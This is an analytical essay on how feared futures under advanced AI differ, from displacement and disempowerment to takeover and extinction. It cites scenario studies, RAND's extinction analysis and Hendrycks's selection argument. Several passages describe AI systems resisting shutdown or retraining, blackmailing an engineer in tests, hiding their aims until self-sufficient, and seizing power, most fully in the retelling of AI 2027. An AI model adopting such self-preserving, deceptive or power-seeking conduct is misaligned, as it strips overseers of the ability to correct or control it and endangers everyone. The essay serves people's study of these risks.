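# Displaced or Exterminated: How Scenarios for Humanity's Future Under Advanced AI Differ

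## The outcomes people fear and the questions that separate them

Fears about advanced artificial intelligence fall into two broad groups. In one, AI systems kill everyone, either on purpose or in the course of doing something else. In the other, AI systems take over people's work, decisions and influence, and humanity survives but no longer runs the world. The two overlap, and one can lead to the other, but they rest on different assumptions about what the AI systems would be like and have to be assessed with different evidence.

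The physicist Stephen Hawking voiced both fears in a single BBC interview, which Rappler dates to 2 December 2014. Asked about improvements to the technology he used to communicate, which relied on a basic form of AI, he answered that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He thought such a system would redesign itself faster and faster. Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) quotes his next remark: "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded." The first remark is about extinction, while "superseded" leaves open what happens to humans after they lose the competition. Superseded species have often died out, but a typist who loses her job to a word processor survives and looks for other work.

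### Two old stories

The ambiguity is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals. He wrote that watches might one day replace clocks, which would then "become extinct like the earlier saurians". But he predicted that people would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better tame than wild. He reasoned that machines needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so neither could do without the other. This dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought a remote prospect. He ended, half-jokingly, by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that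 if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", depicts both feared outcomes, first displacement and then extermination. Robots take over human labour, people stop having children, and the robots then revolt and kill everyone except one builder who still works with his hands.

The mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing took up Butler's version in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one he compared the prospect of thinking machines to the possibility that people might be "superseded by the pig or the rat", and said that the species would feel greatly humbled. In the other he concluded: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Neither passage describes people dying. Turing also pointed his listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel into which Butler had worked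 his letter. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs but thought them probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

The *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, established the violent version in the public mind. In them, a military computer network attacks its makers and its machines hunt the survivors. Rappler referred to the films when it reported Hawking's interview, although the remarks it printed don't mention an attack.

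### What each outcome means

*Extinction* means that no human being is left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word in this strict sense. A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction while anyone remained alive, even if the survivors could not have children. This makes a prediction of extinction much harder to support. People live all over the planet and do not all depend on the same infrastructure, so someone who explains how AI wrecks the world's institutions must still explain what kills the survivors.

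*Civilizational collapse* is a large and persistent loss of the organisation, technology and institutions that sustain present-day global society. Recovery can take centuries, but Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as irreversible only when the survivors have permanently lost the capacity to build any viable civilisation, even one unlike today's.

*Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its future. It is permanent when people have no realistic way to regain that influence. Even a large, healthy and prosperous population can be disempowered. Delegating decisions to machines is not enough to count as disempowerment, because people can often take those decisions back. Disempowerment is *relative* when people stay well off while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, and *absolute* when they can no longer secure basic needs.

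*Displacement*, the broadest of these terms, means that AI systems take over the roles through which people earn, decide and hold influence, whether or not people survive. In an *AI takeover*, by contrast, AI systems act as agents and gain effectively all power against their makers' intentions. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This definition excludes cases in which a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else, or the world grows too complicated for anyone to steer.

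The distinctions affect the arithmetic of risk as well as the vocabulary. Let E stand for any of the three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment) and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability into two pieces:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

A hypothetical forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and thinks one such catastrophe in four would lead to a permanent endpoint. That makes a 5 per cent chance of reaching a permanent endpoint through catastrophe, which is only the first piece. The second piece covers futures in which humanity loses its influence without any catastrophe on the way, and a forecaster who leaves it out is implicitly giving those futures a probability of zero.

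### Displaced without a takeover, taken over without extinction

Suppose the clerks at an insurance company train an AI system to settle claims, and the company then dismisses them. Its competitors do the same, followed by law firms and the tax office. The clerks have lost their income and their say in how the work is done, but shareholders and ministers still give the orders, and the AI systems carry them out. This is displacement, possibly on a vast scale, without any AI having seized control.

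Suppose a group of AI systems gains control of the armies, banks and power grids, and its only concern with people is to stop them from switching it off. Bales points out that this might require little more than keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. People could go on raising children and running shops under rulers they could not remove, so a takeover could leave everyone alive.

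Bales names three losses that help distinguish these cases. *Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power, where power means the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and keeping up friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The people in the second case are disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated. The clerks may be closer to the reverse, because their daily lives are in trouble but some humans still influence those decisions.

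If humanity died out, it would almost certainly lose its influence too, unless machines carried out some plan on its behalf. Disenfranchisement, however, would make extinction more likely without guaranteeing it. Many important decisions now pass through people who care whether humanity continues, and Bales regards this as a safeguard that disenfranchisement would remove.

Everyday talk of "doom" does not distinguish between these outcomes. A person's *p(doom)* is their probability of an AI catastrophe, but some people mean only extinction by it while others include permanent disempowerment, which also affects how survey results should be read. *Levels of Doom*, a forum post, reports similar confusion over "disempowerment", which some people hear as a polite word for extinction and others as a description of life as they already know it, since plenty of people feel powerless now and are all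 right. The post also argues that many of the reasons for expecting extinction still support expecting disempowerment if the AI systems care about humanity just enough to preserve it. This seems right, and it means that an objection that defeats only the extinction claim may leave most of the worry unanswered.

### Seven scenarios compared

The table compares seven futures that recur in the debate. The durations are rough and follow from the mechanism in each case, not from a forecast.

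| Scenario | Do people survive? | Who directs events? | Is harm intended? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate killing | No | AI systems that treat people as a threat | Yes, as a means to safety | Days to years, after a possibly long preparation |
| Death as a side effect | No | AI systems busy with projects of their own | No; they are indifferent | As long as the projects take to ruin the conditions for life |
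| Takeover with survivors | Yes, in large or small numbers | AI systems | Control is intended; suffering need not be | A quick or slow seizure, then indefinite rule |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes, at least at first | No single party; firms and states that rely on AI | No | Years to generations |
| Starvation in a machine economy | No, or only those who own something | Markets, and whoever owns the resources | No | Years to decades after wages fall too low |
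| Coexistence | Yes | People, or people and AI systems under shared rules | No | Open-ended |
| Welcomed succession | Perhaps not | AI systems, with the blessing of some people | No; supporters regard it as inheritance | Probably generations |

Scenarios in which AI intends harm are rarer in the table than in the films. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because a badly specified objective, reckless deployment or human misuse can each do enormous damage without malice from the AI. The best-known argument that AI will cause human extinction, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise assumes only that AI is indifferent to people.

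Takeover with survivors and gradual loss of influence can end in much the same place, with people alive and unable to change course. A takeover has a culprit that someone could in principle catch in the act, whereas in the gradual process that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe, every step may be a sensible decision by a person with the authority to make it. In the starvation row, displacement itself kills, because people who can earn nothing and own nothing cannot buy food, even if the machines never attack anyone.

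Speed does not separate the scenarios cleanly. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* groups AI disasters into four families. The one it describes as apparently the most discussed, in which malign AI agents control the future, has a fast version, where the systems promptly devise a plan to destroy humanity, and a slow one, where they accumulate social and economic power. Both versions make the same assumption about what the systems want.

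The table has no separate row for another of the AI Impacts families, in which AI empowers people with bad aims. Some critics think this is the only real danger. Common Dreams quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk comes from "technofascists" who control the software. A dictator with obedient AI systems could disempower nearly everyone, but some humans would still be making the decisions, so this outcome differs from humanity as a whole losing its influence.

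### Russell and Wang in November 2026

In November 2026, NDTV asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's most widely used textbook, whether people would lose control of AI gradually or suddenly. He thought either was possible. In the gradual case, people hand more and more of the running of civilisation to machines. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job, and the same happens at every level above him and in governments and universities. As people do less of the thinking, they become worse at it, rely on the machines more, and hand over more. Russell called the end of this process "the cognitive enfeeblement of the human race".

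On the fast route, the machines decide that people are a threat and annihilate them. In Russell's extravagant examples, the machines might divert the sun's radiation for a few days, freezing the planet and killing everyone in about 72 hours, or strip the oxygen from the air. The 72-hour figure looks doubtful, since the oceans and the atmosphere store far too much heat for the Earth to freeze solid in three days. Russell's underlying point, that a more capable adversary could use means that people do not understand, does not depend on the example, but it is very hard to test.

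At a conference the same month, Russell described a future between the two. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he imagined AI systems taking over the internet so that nobody could switch them off. Shutting down the internet to regain control would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill thousands or even millions of people, so the world would have to choose between economic collapse and living with these systems. In the table, this is a takeover with survivors. He also doubted that displaced workers would find new jobs, because it is unclear what other work is left once machines can do both physical and mental work.

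Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, addressed only the loss of control. His post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) dates to 22 November 2026, announced that superintelligence was arriving. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes its central sentence: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Wang wanted technology that gives all humans more agency. The word "handover" describes something that people do, and could decline to do, rather than something that machines do to them.

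Wang also wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If both judgements are right, refusing the handover means refusing to build certain systems, and Wang did say that the industry would have to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang gave no hint of the alternative. Fithian himself proposed that laboratories stop training new frontier models at once and that a deal be negotiated with China. Wang's follow-up the next day was somewhat more concrete. He cited Meta's delay of its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people and customers instead of on recursive self-improvement.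 Such measures might slow the arrival of systems that nobody can control, but they do less about displacement, because the systems a company uses to serve its customers can also replace those customers at work.

### Misaligned aims and the pull towards resources

Most of the scenarios in which AI systems direct events assume that the systems are *misaligned*, meaning that their aims differ from those their developers intended. A system can have an aim in this sense without having an inner life, just as a chess program aims to win by picking moves that lead towards winning. Developers of current AI systems train each system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into the code, and more than one aim can produce the same good scores. If developers reward answers that users rate highly, the system may come to favour answers that are true or answers that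 users like to hear. These are usually the same answers, so the developers may not learn which kind the system favours until the two differ.

A misaligned system could still be harmless, but *instrumental convergence* adds to the worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in 2012, and Bales reconstructs it in steps. Some AI systems will be goal-driven, either because their designers find that useful or because training happens to produce it. Money, energy, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A system that aims to prove theorems and a system that aims to sell shoes therefore both have a reason to seek these things and to avoid being switched off, since neither can finish its work afterwards. Because having more of these things usually means more success, the systems may not stop at a modest amount. The argument doesn't require anyone to program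 a desire for power or a dislike of people.

Russell reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Companies now train AI systems to imitate what people have written and said, and people want to be rich, stay alive and gain power, so he expects the systems to pick up the same objectives. As evidence he cites tests in which systems that expected a shutdown searched an engineer's email and blackmailed him. A staged test can show that a system will do this in that setting, but Russell's claim that "instinct" is the cause is an interpretation. A system that copied human ambition might also have copied some human sympathy, whereas the instrumental argument gives no reason to expect any.

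Bales himself doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. Much depends on what he calls the scope of a goal. A trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how, has a use for every resource it can reach, while one that aims only to advise on a particular trade within the next minute has a use for almost none. He considers it an open empirical question which sort of goal advanced systems will have. Other critics argue that a machine can't have goals in the relevant sense unless it cares about something, which they think requires a body and a social world. Bales takes this objection seriously but doesn't find it decisive, because future systems might meet the requirement or might be dangerous without meeting it.

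AI systems could also gain power without people losing any. Bales shows that assuming otherwise confuses two meanings of "power." Power *over* someone leaves that person with less, at least when it is illegitimate, but power *to* do things need not take any from others. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and influential, and her patients can do more as well. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so it implies human disempowerment only with another premise. For example, the systems might take resources that are in limited supply, use what they have in ways that make the world less habitable, or decide that they need to control people.

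The last of these works only within a certain range of ability. A weak system cannot control people, and a very strong one has little reason to, because it has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their resistance. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and says it may not exist, because any system strong enough to dominate people might already be too strong to benefit from doing so. Beyond that range, he thinks systems might leave people alone, especially if the systems' goals are narrow, but they would also have lost one incentive not to harm people. Butler's horses and dogs would be in this situation once the machines could breed without them. What happened to people then would depend on whether the systems' goals gave human survival any weight, and on who controlled the land, energy and food that people need to live.

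## The case that AI would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that a sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone, because it would give human survival no weight and would soon control everything people need to live. They made this case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, makes much the same case in its essay *The Problem*. The "it" in the book's title is artificial superintelligence, which the essay defines as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones.

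*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The warning does not claim certainty, since a brilliant doctor might save the friend, but that chance is no reason to drink. Its authors still think survival is very unlikely, and the institute's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon.

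Some people inside the AI companies share part of this fear. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who heads the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Washington Times, 2026). Saying that AI could kill everyone is much weaker than saying it would, and people who agree that AI might kill everyone may have different routes in mind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for example, includes under "doom" human attackers who use AI to obtain weapons, a danger that plays no part in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

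### The argument in four premises

The argument assumes that someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Its premises are:

1. Training produces an AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended.
2. More resources and more control would help the AI to achieve almost any such aims.
3. People use some of those resources, and they could build a rival AI.
4. In a conflict over resources and control, a far more capable agent defeats a less capable one.

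If all four hold, people lose the things they need to live, and Yudkowsky and Soares infer that everyone dies.

The claim about unintended aims rests on the fact that good scores in training do not show which aims a system has acquired. The institute compares training to natural selection, which favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes. People ended up wanting things that used to go along with doing so, such as sweet and fatty food, and kept wanting them after the invention of junk food. The comparison has limits, because developers, unlike natural selection, can test a system, see what went wrong and train it again.

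Yudkowsky answers that the test that matters comes only once. In the online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay, he imagined a city raising a dragon. What the keepers learn from the harmless baby has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up. A critic agreed that the two situations differ but asked which differences matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That seems a fair question, because an untested step can go well. The critic added that it probably would not go well if the AI were already working against its developers. Such an AI may behave well only until it can win, so the developers would learn very little from good test results.

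The premise about resources restates the instrumental convergence argument, and *The Problem* adds a reason to expect advanced systems to have the kind of aims that argument requires. The chess program Stockfish tries to win whatever its opponent does, and changes its plans as soon as the opponent blocks them. An AI that could carry out a large engineering project over several years would need the same persistence, and companies want AI that can do such work. Such an AI would treat retraining as an obstacle, much like being switched off, because a system with a new aim would not finish the original job. Bales's doubt about open-ended goals applies here, since a system could be very persistent about building a bridge and have no further use for resources once the bridge was built.

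People get in the way by using land, water, food and sunlight. They are also a potential threat, because anyone who has built one superintelligence might build a second with different aims. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would have little reason to keep people as trading partners, because people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. As an example, the institute cites the surplus horses that people turned into glue once they had cars for transport.

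As for who would win, the institute asks readers to picture the AI as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. In a week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. The institute concedes that they would not produce two hundred years' worth of technology in that time, because experiments take time, but it expects them to plan so carefully that they would need few experiments.

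Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption, that one AI can do the intellectual work of a person with a remote job. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone with enough computers to train it can then run a great many copies. The copies could come to outnumber people and control more resources, even if none of them was a genius.

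How fast AI improves also affects this premise, and the institute overstates the speed. It claims that AI far surpasses people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A critic in the online discussion replied that this was false of chess, essay writing and programming, and a defender of the essay admitted that the wording was exaggerated. If AI systems stay near human ability for a few years, people could use them to study and guard against their successors. The critic thought that three years near human ability would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

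Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 66 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, each needs about 97 per cent. Yudkowsky warns against what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people set the later probabilities too low because they have not really imagined the earlier steps coming true. He has a point about the last premise, because a human victory is hard to picture once a reader has imagined an AI that far surpasses all of humanity and competes with it for land. His warning applies less clearly to the premise about unintended aims, because the only step before it is that someone builds the system.

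### Power, side effects and malice

An AI could defeat humanity without killing people, so the argument also requires a reason they would die. An AI might kill people to gain or keep power, because they could switch it off or build a competitor. It might also kill them as its industry grows, by taking the resources they need to live or making their surroundings uninhabitable. A third possibility, familiar from films, is that it wants to harm people.

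Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on the struggle for power and the side effects of growth, not on malice. Their institute compares the AI's attitude towards humans to builders' attitude towards the crabgrass on a construction site. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

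The case relies on two causes, rivalry with people for power and the side effects of an AI's industry, which apply to AIs of different strength. Bales's "Goldilocks zone" is a problem for the first, because an AI strong enough to have nothing to fear from people has no motive to kill them for power. Such an AI would probably also have the largest industry, so the danger from side effects would be greatest. Even an AI that did fear people could police the laboratories instead of killing everyone, although permanent surveillance of billions of resourceful people might take more effort than killing them.

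According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the book's story ends with humanity dying as a side effect of an AI's industrial growth, not in a coordinated strike. The fictional AI, named Sable, builds more and more fusion plants until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant. The reviewer considers the book's general vagueness about how people would die a weakness in its argument. The book's answer is that an Aztec warrior could not have understood a Spanish gun before seeing one used.

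### How industry could overheat the Earth

Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), which is the world's annual consumption, a little over 600 billion billion joules, divided by the 31.6 million seconds in a year.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the planet intercepts as much of it as a flat disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres would, or about 174,000 terawatts. The Earth reflects roughly 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 120,000 terawatts or so, which is 6,000 times the power people use.

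If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, the number of years until it matches the absorbed sunlight is:

years = ln(6,000) / ln(1 + g)

At 30 per cent a year this is 8.70 divided by 0.262, or about 33 years, and at 3 per cent it is about 294 years. The table also gives two earlier stages, with the warming each would eventually cause if nothing else about the climate changed.

| Energy use as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use | Reached at 30% growth | Reached at 3% growth | Eventual warming before feedbacks |
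|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 terawatts | 16 years | 139 years | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 12,000 terawatts | 24 years | 216 years | 7°C |
| 100% | 120,000 terawatts | 33 years | 294 years | 54°C |

The warming figures follow from the fact that a planet radiates energy into space in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. When industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight, the Earth has to radiate twice as much as before, so its absolute temperature must rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 19 per cent. That would take the average surface temperature from about 288 kelvin (15°C) to about 342 kelvin (69°C).

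People would be in mortal danger long before that. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. These feedbacks would probably more than double the 7°C in the middle row. Sweating cannot cool a person in fully humid air at about 35°C, and crops would fail in many places before it got that hot. Much of the Earth could become unlivable at around a tenth of the final figure. With the faster growth, that point comes about nine years before the end. The oceans would delay the warming by some years because they heat up slowly.

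The calculation applies to energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, and to energy that machines beam down from space. It doesn't apply in the same way to solar panels on the ground, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. Machines powered by these panels would instead take the land and sunlight that crops need.

The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. The institute thinks the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months. Multiplying present energy use by 600 takes a little over nine doublings. To do that in six months, a machine economy that already used as much energy as the whole world does today would have to double about every three weeks. Some insects multiply that fast, but no heavy industry has come close. The waste products that the institute also mentions might do their damage sooner than the heat.

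A human economy that kept growing at 3 per cent would reach the same limit, but its owners would suffer from the heat and have good reason to stop. Growth becomes lethal only if whoever directs it does not need a habitable Earth and nobody else can stop it. An indifferent AI might still limit its growth on Earth for reasons of its own, or expand into space instead, and critics say that sparing people would take very little of its resources.

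### From disaster to no survivors

The argument is weakest where it moves from a disaster to the death of every person, because people live in so many different environments. According to *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would also require that people be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it well enough to survive.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this step in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to prove it wrong. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Their report, *On the Extinction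 Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to do harm, according to The Sociable.

The team did not think nuclear war could kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to target the whole population or irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if an AI set fire to the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the species.

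Disease came closer to killing everyone. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would still have to reach them. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

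Ordinary climate change did not qualify as an extinction threat, because people could move to cooler places, if necessary to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could leave people with no refuge. An AI would have to get these gases produced on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

The hypothesis therefore did not come through intact. In two of the three cases the team thought extinction possible but immensely hard to bring about. It also identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that the attempt would fail without any one of them:

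- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to keep its actions hidden for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, since it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse

Vermeer adds that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. This contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares less than it seems to, because RAND studied deliberate attempts to cause extinction using three known dangers, not an economy of machines that grows until it crowds people out. Such an economy could cause extinction without that being its objective. It would also be harder to outlast, since people in a shelter can wait for radiation to fade or an epidemic to end, but the machine economy would keep growing.

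The study is stronger evidence against extinction by a single sudden blow. Nuclear war would leave survivors, an epidemic would probably miss communities that had isolated themselves, and enormous quantities of greenhouse gases would have to be produced without anyone stopping it. A superintelligence might have means that RAND's team never thought of, but nobody can test this now, and it makes the conclusion depend almost entirely on how far the AI's abilities exceed our own.

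### The AI's need for power plants and chip factories

A separate objection also concerns whether an AI could carry on without people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". An AI Impacts blog post replies that an AI that did this in a world like ours would also destroy itself.

AI systems run on electricity from grids that people operate and repair. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Only a few companies can carry out each step, in factories around the world, and much of what their engineers know exists only in their heads. Other organisations have found such expertise hard to copy. If all those people died, the power stations would break down and nobody would make new chips.

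The post considers several ways the AI might solve this problem. It might work out how to do all of this by itself, but without practice it could not be sure of succeeding, and a mistake would ruin its plans. It might practise first, but people would notice an AI making its own semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its aims. It might persuade or force the necessary workers to carry on, but it would have to control a great many people in many countries.

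Finally, an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, and could destroy itself along with humanity, as some murderers kill themselves along with their victims. But the argument that an AI would seek power and resources depends on it having long-term goals, so an AI without them would also have less reason to attack.

A commenter on the post complained that its author had not really tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and had overlooked obvious partial solutions. An AI could, for example, stockpile chips, shut down most of its copies, and rely on the existing machinery while robots learned to maintain it. Five to seven years is a long time for a system that thinks much faster than people do. The commenter thought the open question was how long such an AI would need the Earth to stay hospitable to people. The answer surely depends on how many capable robots it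 has at the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also accept the objection and reply that a capable AI would wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. It would be waiting for what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines this as AI systems combined with factories, mines, chip plants and robots that can keep increasing their own numbers without human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could keep their power plants running, repair what broke and mine new materials.

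Waiting has risks for the AI as well. Its developers might discover its aims and retrain it, or another company might build a rival. An AI that expected to be replaced within months might attack too early and fail, perhaps after doing terrible damage. But an AI that waited would not necessarily have to build its independent economy in secret. Companies already have a commercial reason to automate mines, factories and power stations, and the AI could let them do it. This weakens the blog post's point about detection.

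If the AI does wait, displacement comes before extinction. Machines would have to take over most of the economy's physical work before the AI no longer needed the people who now do it. The change would be visible, but people might keep calling it progress until quite late. Displacement would also have to come before death by overheating, because an industry large enough to heat the planet would be unlikely to depend on people for repairs.

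### The extinction ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of an AI that waits. This online scenario describes the coming years in stages of a few months. Its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. It is based partly on trend extrapolations and about 25 tabletop exercises, and it has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, they keep racing, and humanity dies out in 2030.

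The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI system to help build the next. One of these systems, Agent-4, ends up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4.

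The successor, Agent-5, takes power by giving excellent advice, trading favours and making itself indispensable to officials. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other's weapons, let their AIs run special economic zones full of robot factories. The robot economy doubles in about a year or less, and by the end of 2028 it produces a million new robots a month. In 2029 the AIs negotiate a peace and merge into a single system, Consensus-1, which people believe will serve both countries. Diseases and poverty disappear. Most people live on a generous basic income or still do jobs that no longer matter.

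By early 2030 the factories have filled the zones and parts of the ocean, and the only space left for more is where people live. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around the people there. It then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. It keeps scans of the victims' brains for possible study or revival.

This ending combines two of the causes of death. Consensus-1 kills people on purpose, but by then they are no danger to it and are merely in the way of its factories. It also meets RAND's four conditions in turn: it controls the factories and the weapons, it has human helpers who don't know what they are helping with, it no longer needs people to keep it running, and finally it decides to kill everyone.

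*AI 2027* makes the argument easier to picture, but it is not evidence that the argument is right. A story with this many specific steps is less likely to come true than the general claim it illustrates. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one possible future among many and says that its forecasts are much less certain after 2026. A later clarification of the forecast gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to match people in general ability, with median estimates somewhat later. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a subsequent update expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence, but gave no date for the end of humanity.

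The order of events stays the same if the dates are later. In the story, the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future is December 2027, about two and a half years before Consensus-1 kills anyone. For most of that time, people are richer and healthier than ever, and each week without trouble makes them more confident that the AI is safe.

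## The case that AI would outcompete us as a new species

Consensus-1 and Sable, the AIs in the two extinction stories, each have their own aims and the power to pursue them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people could lose control of their future without any single AI like that. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he imagines many companies and governments running many different AI systems. Systems spread if they help their owners beat rivals, whether or not they are good for people in general. He contrasts a "fanatical optimizer" that destroys humanity with evolutionary forces that erode it.

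### Selection without a plan

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which involves genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must leave more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies adapt their systems to different jobs, so the systems vary. Developers build new systems from old code, data and designs, or imitate competitors' systems, so traits persist without biological reproduction. People copy the systems that do well and abandon the rest, as they abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers such as Chrome.

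Hendrycks bases this on the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads in any population. If copies are faithful, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose 1 per cent of a population of AI agents work under looser rules than the others, and companies copy them 10 per cent more often in each round of replacement. After about 48 rounds, the agents with looser rules would make up half the population. If companies replaced their agents every week, that would take less than a year.

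Hendrycks expects agents with looser rules to have this kind of advantage. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents can do everything the first company's can and more. They therefore tend to earn more, and competitors copy them. Armies face the same pressure. In his example, commanders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but expect certain defeat if the enemy uses them and they don't. They may well take the risk. A careful developer cannot solve the problem alone, because less careful developers will sell agents that outcompete the safe ones.

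### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks predicts that the most influential AIs will be selfish in the biologist's sense. A selfish agent behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or design, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish because they go on to father more cubs themselves. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless can also be selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Hendrycks also calls AIs selfish if they help one another but not people.

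Such a broad definition makes the prediction easier to defend and less alarming. If leaving workers jobless counts as selfish, then so does a spreadsheet that replaces bookkeepers. The danger comes from a narrower group of traits that Hendrycks expects to help agents spread, including deceiving people, gathering power and being hard to switch off. Whether those traits do help depends on what customers, regulators and rivals reward.

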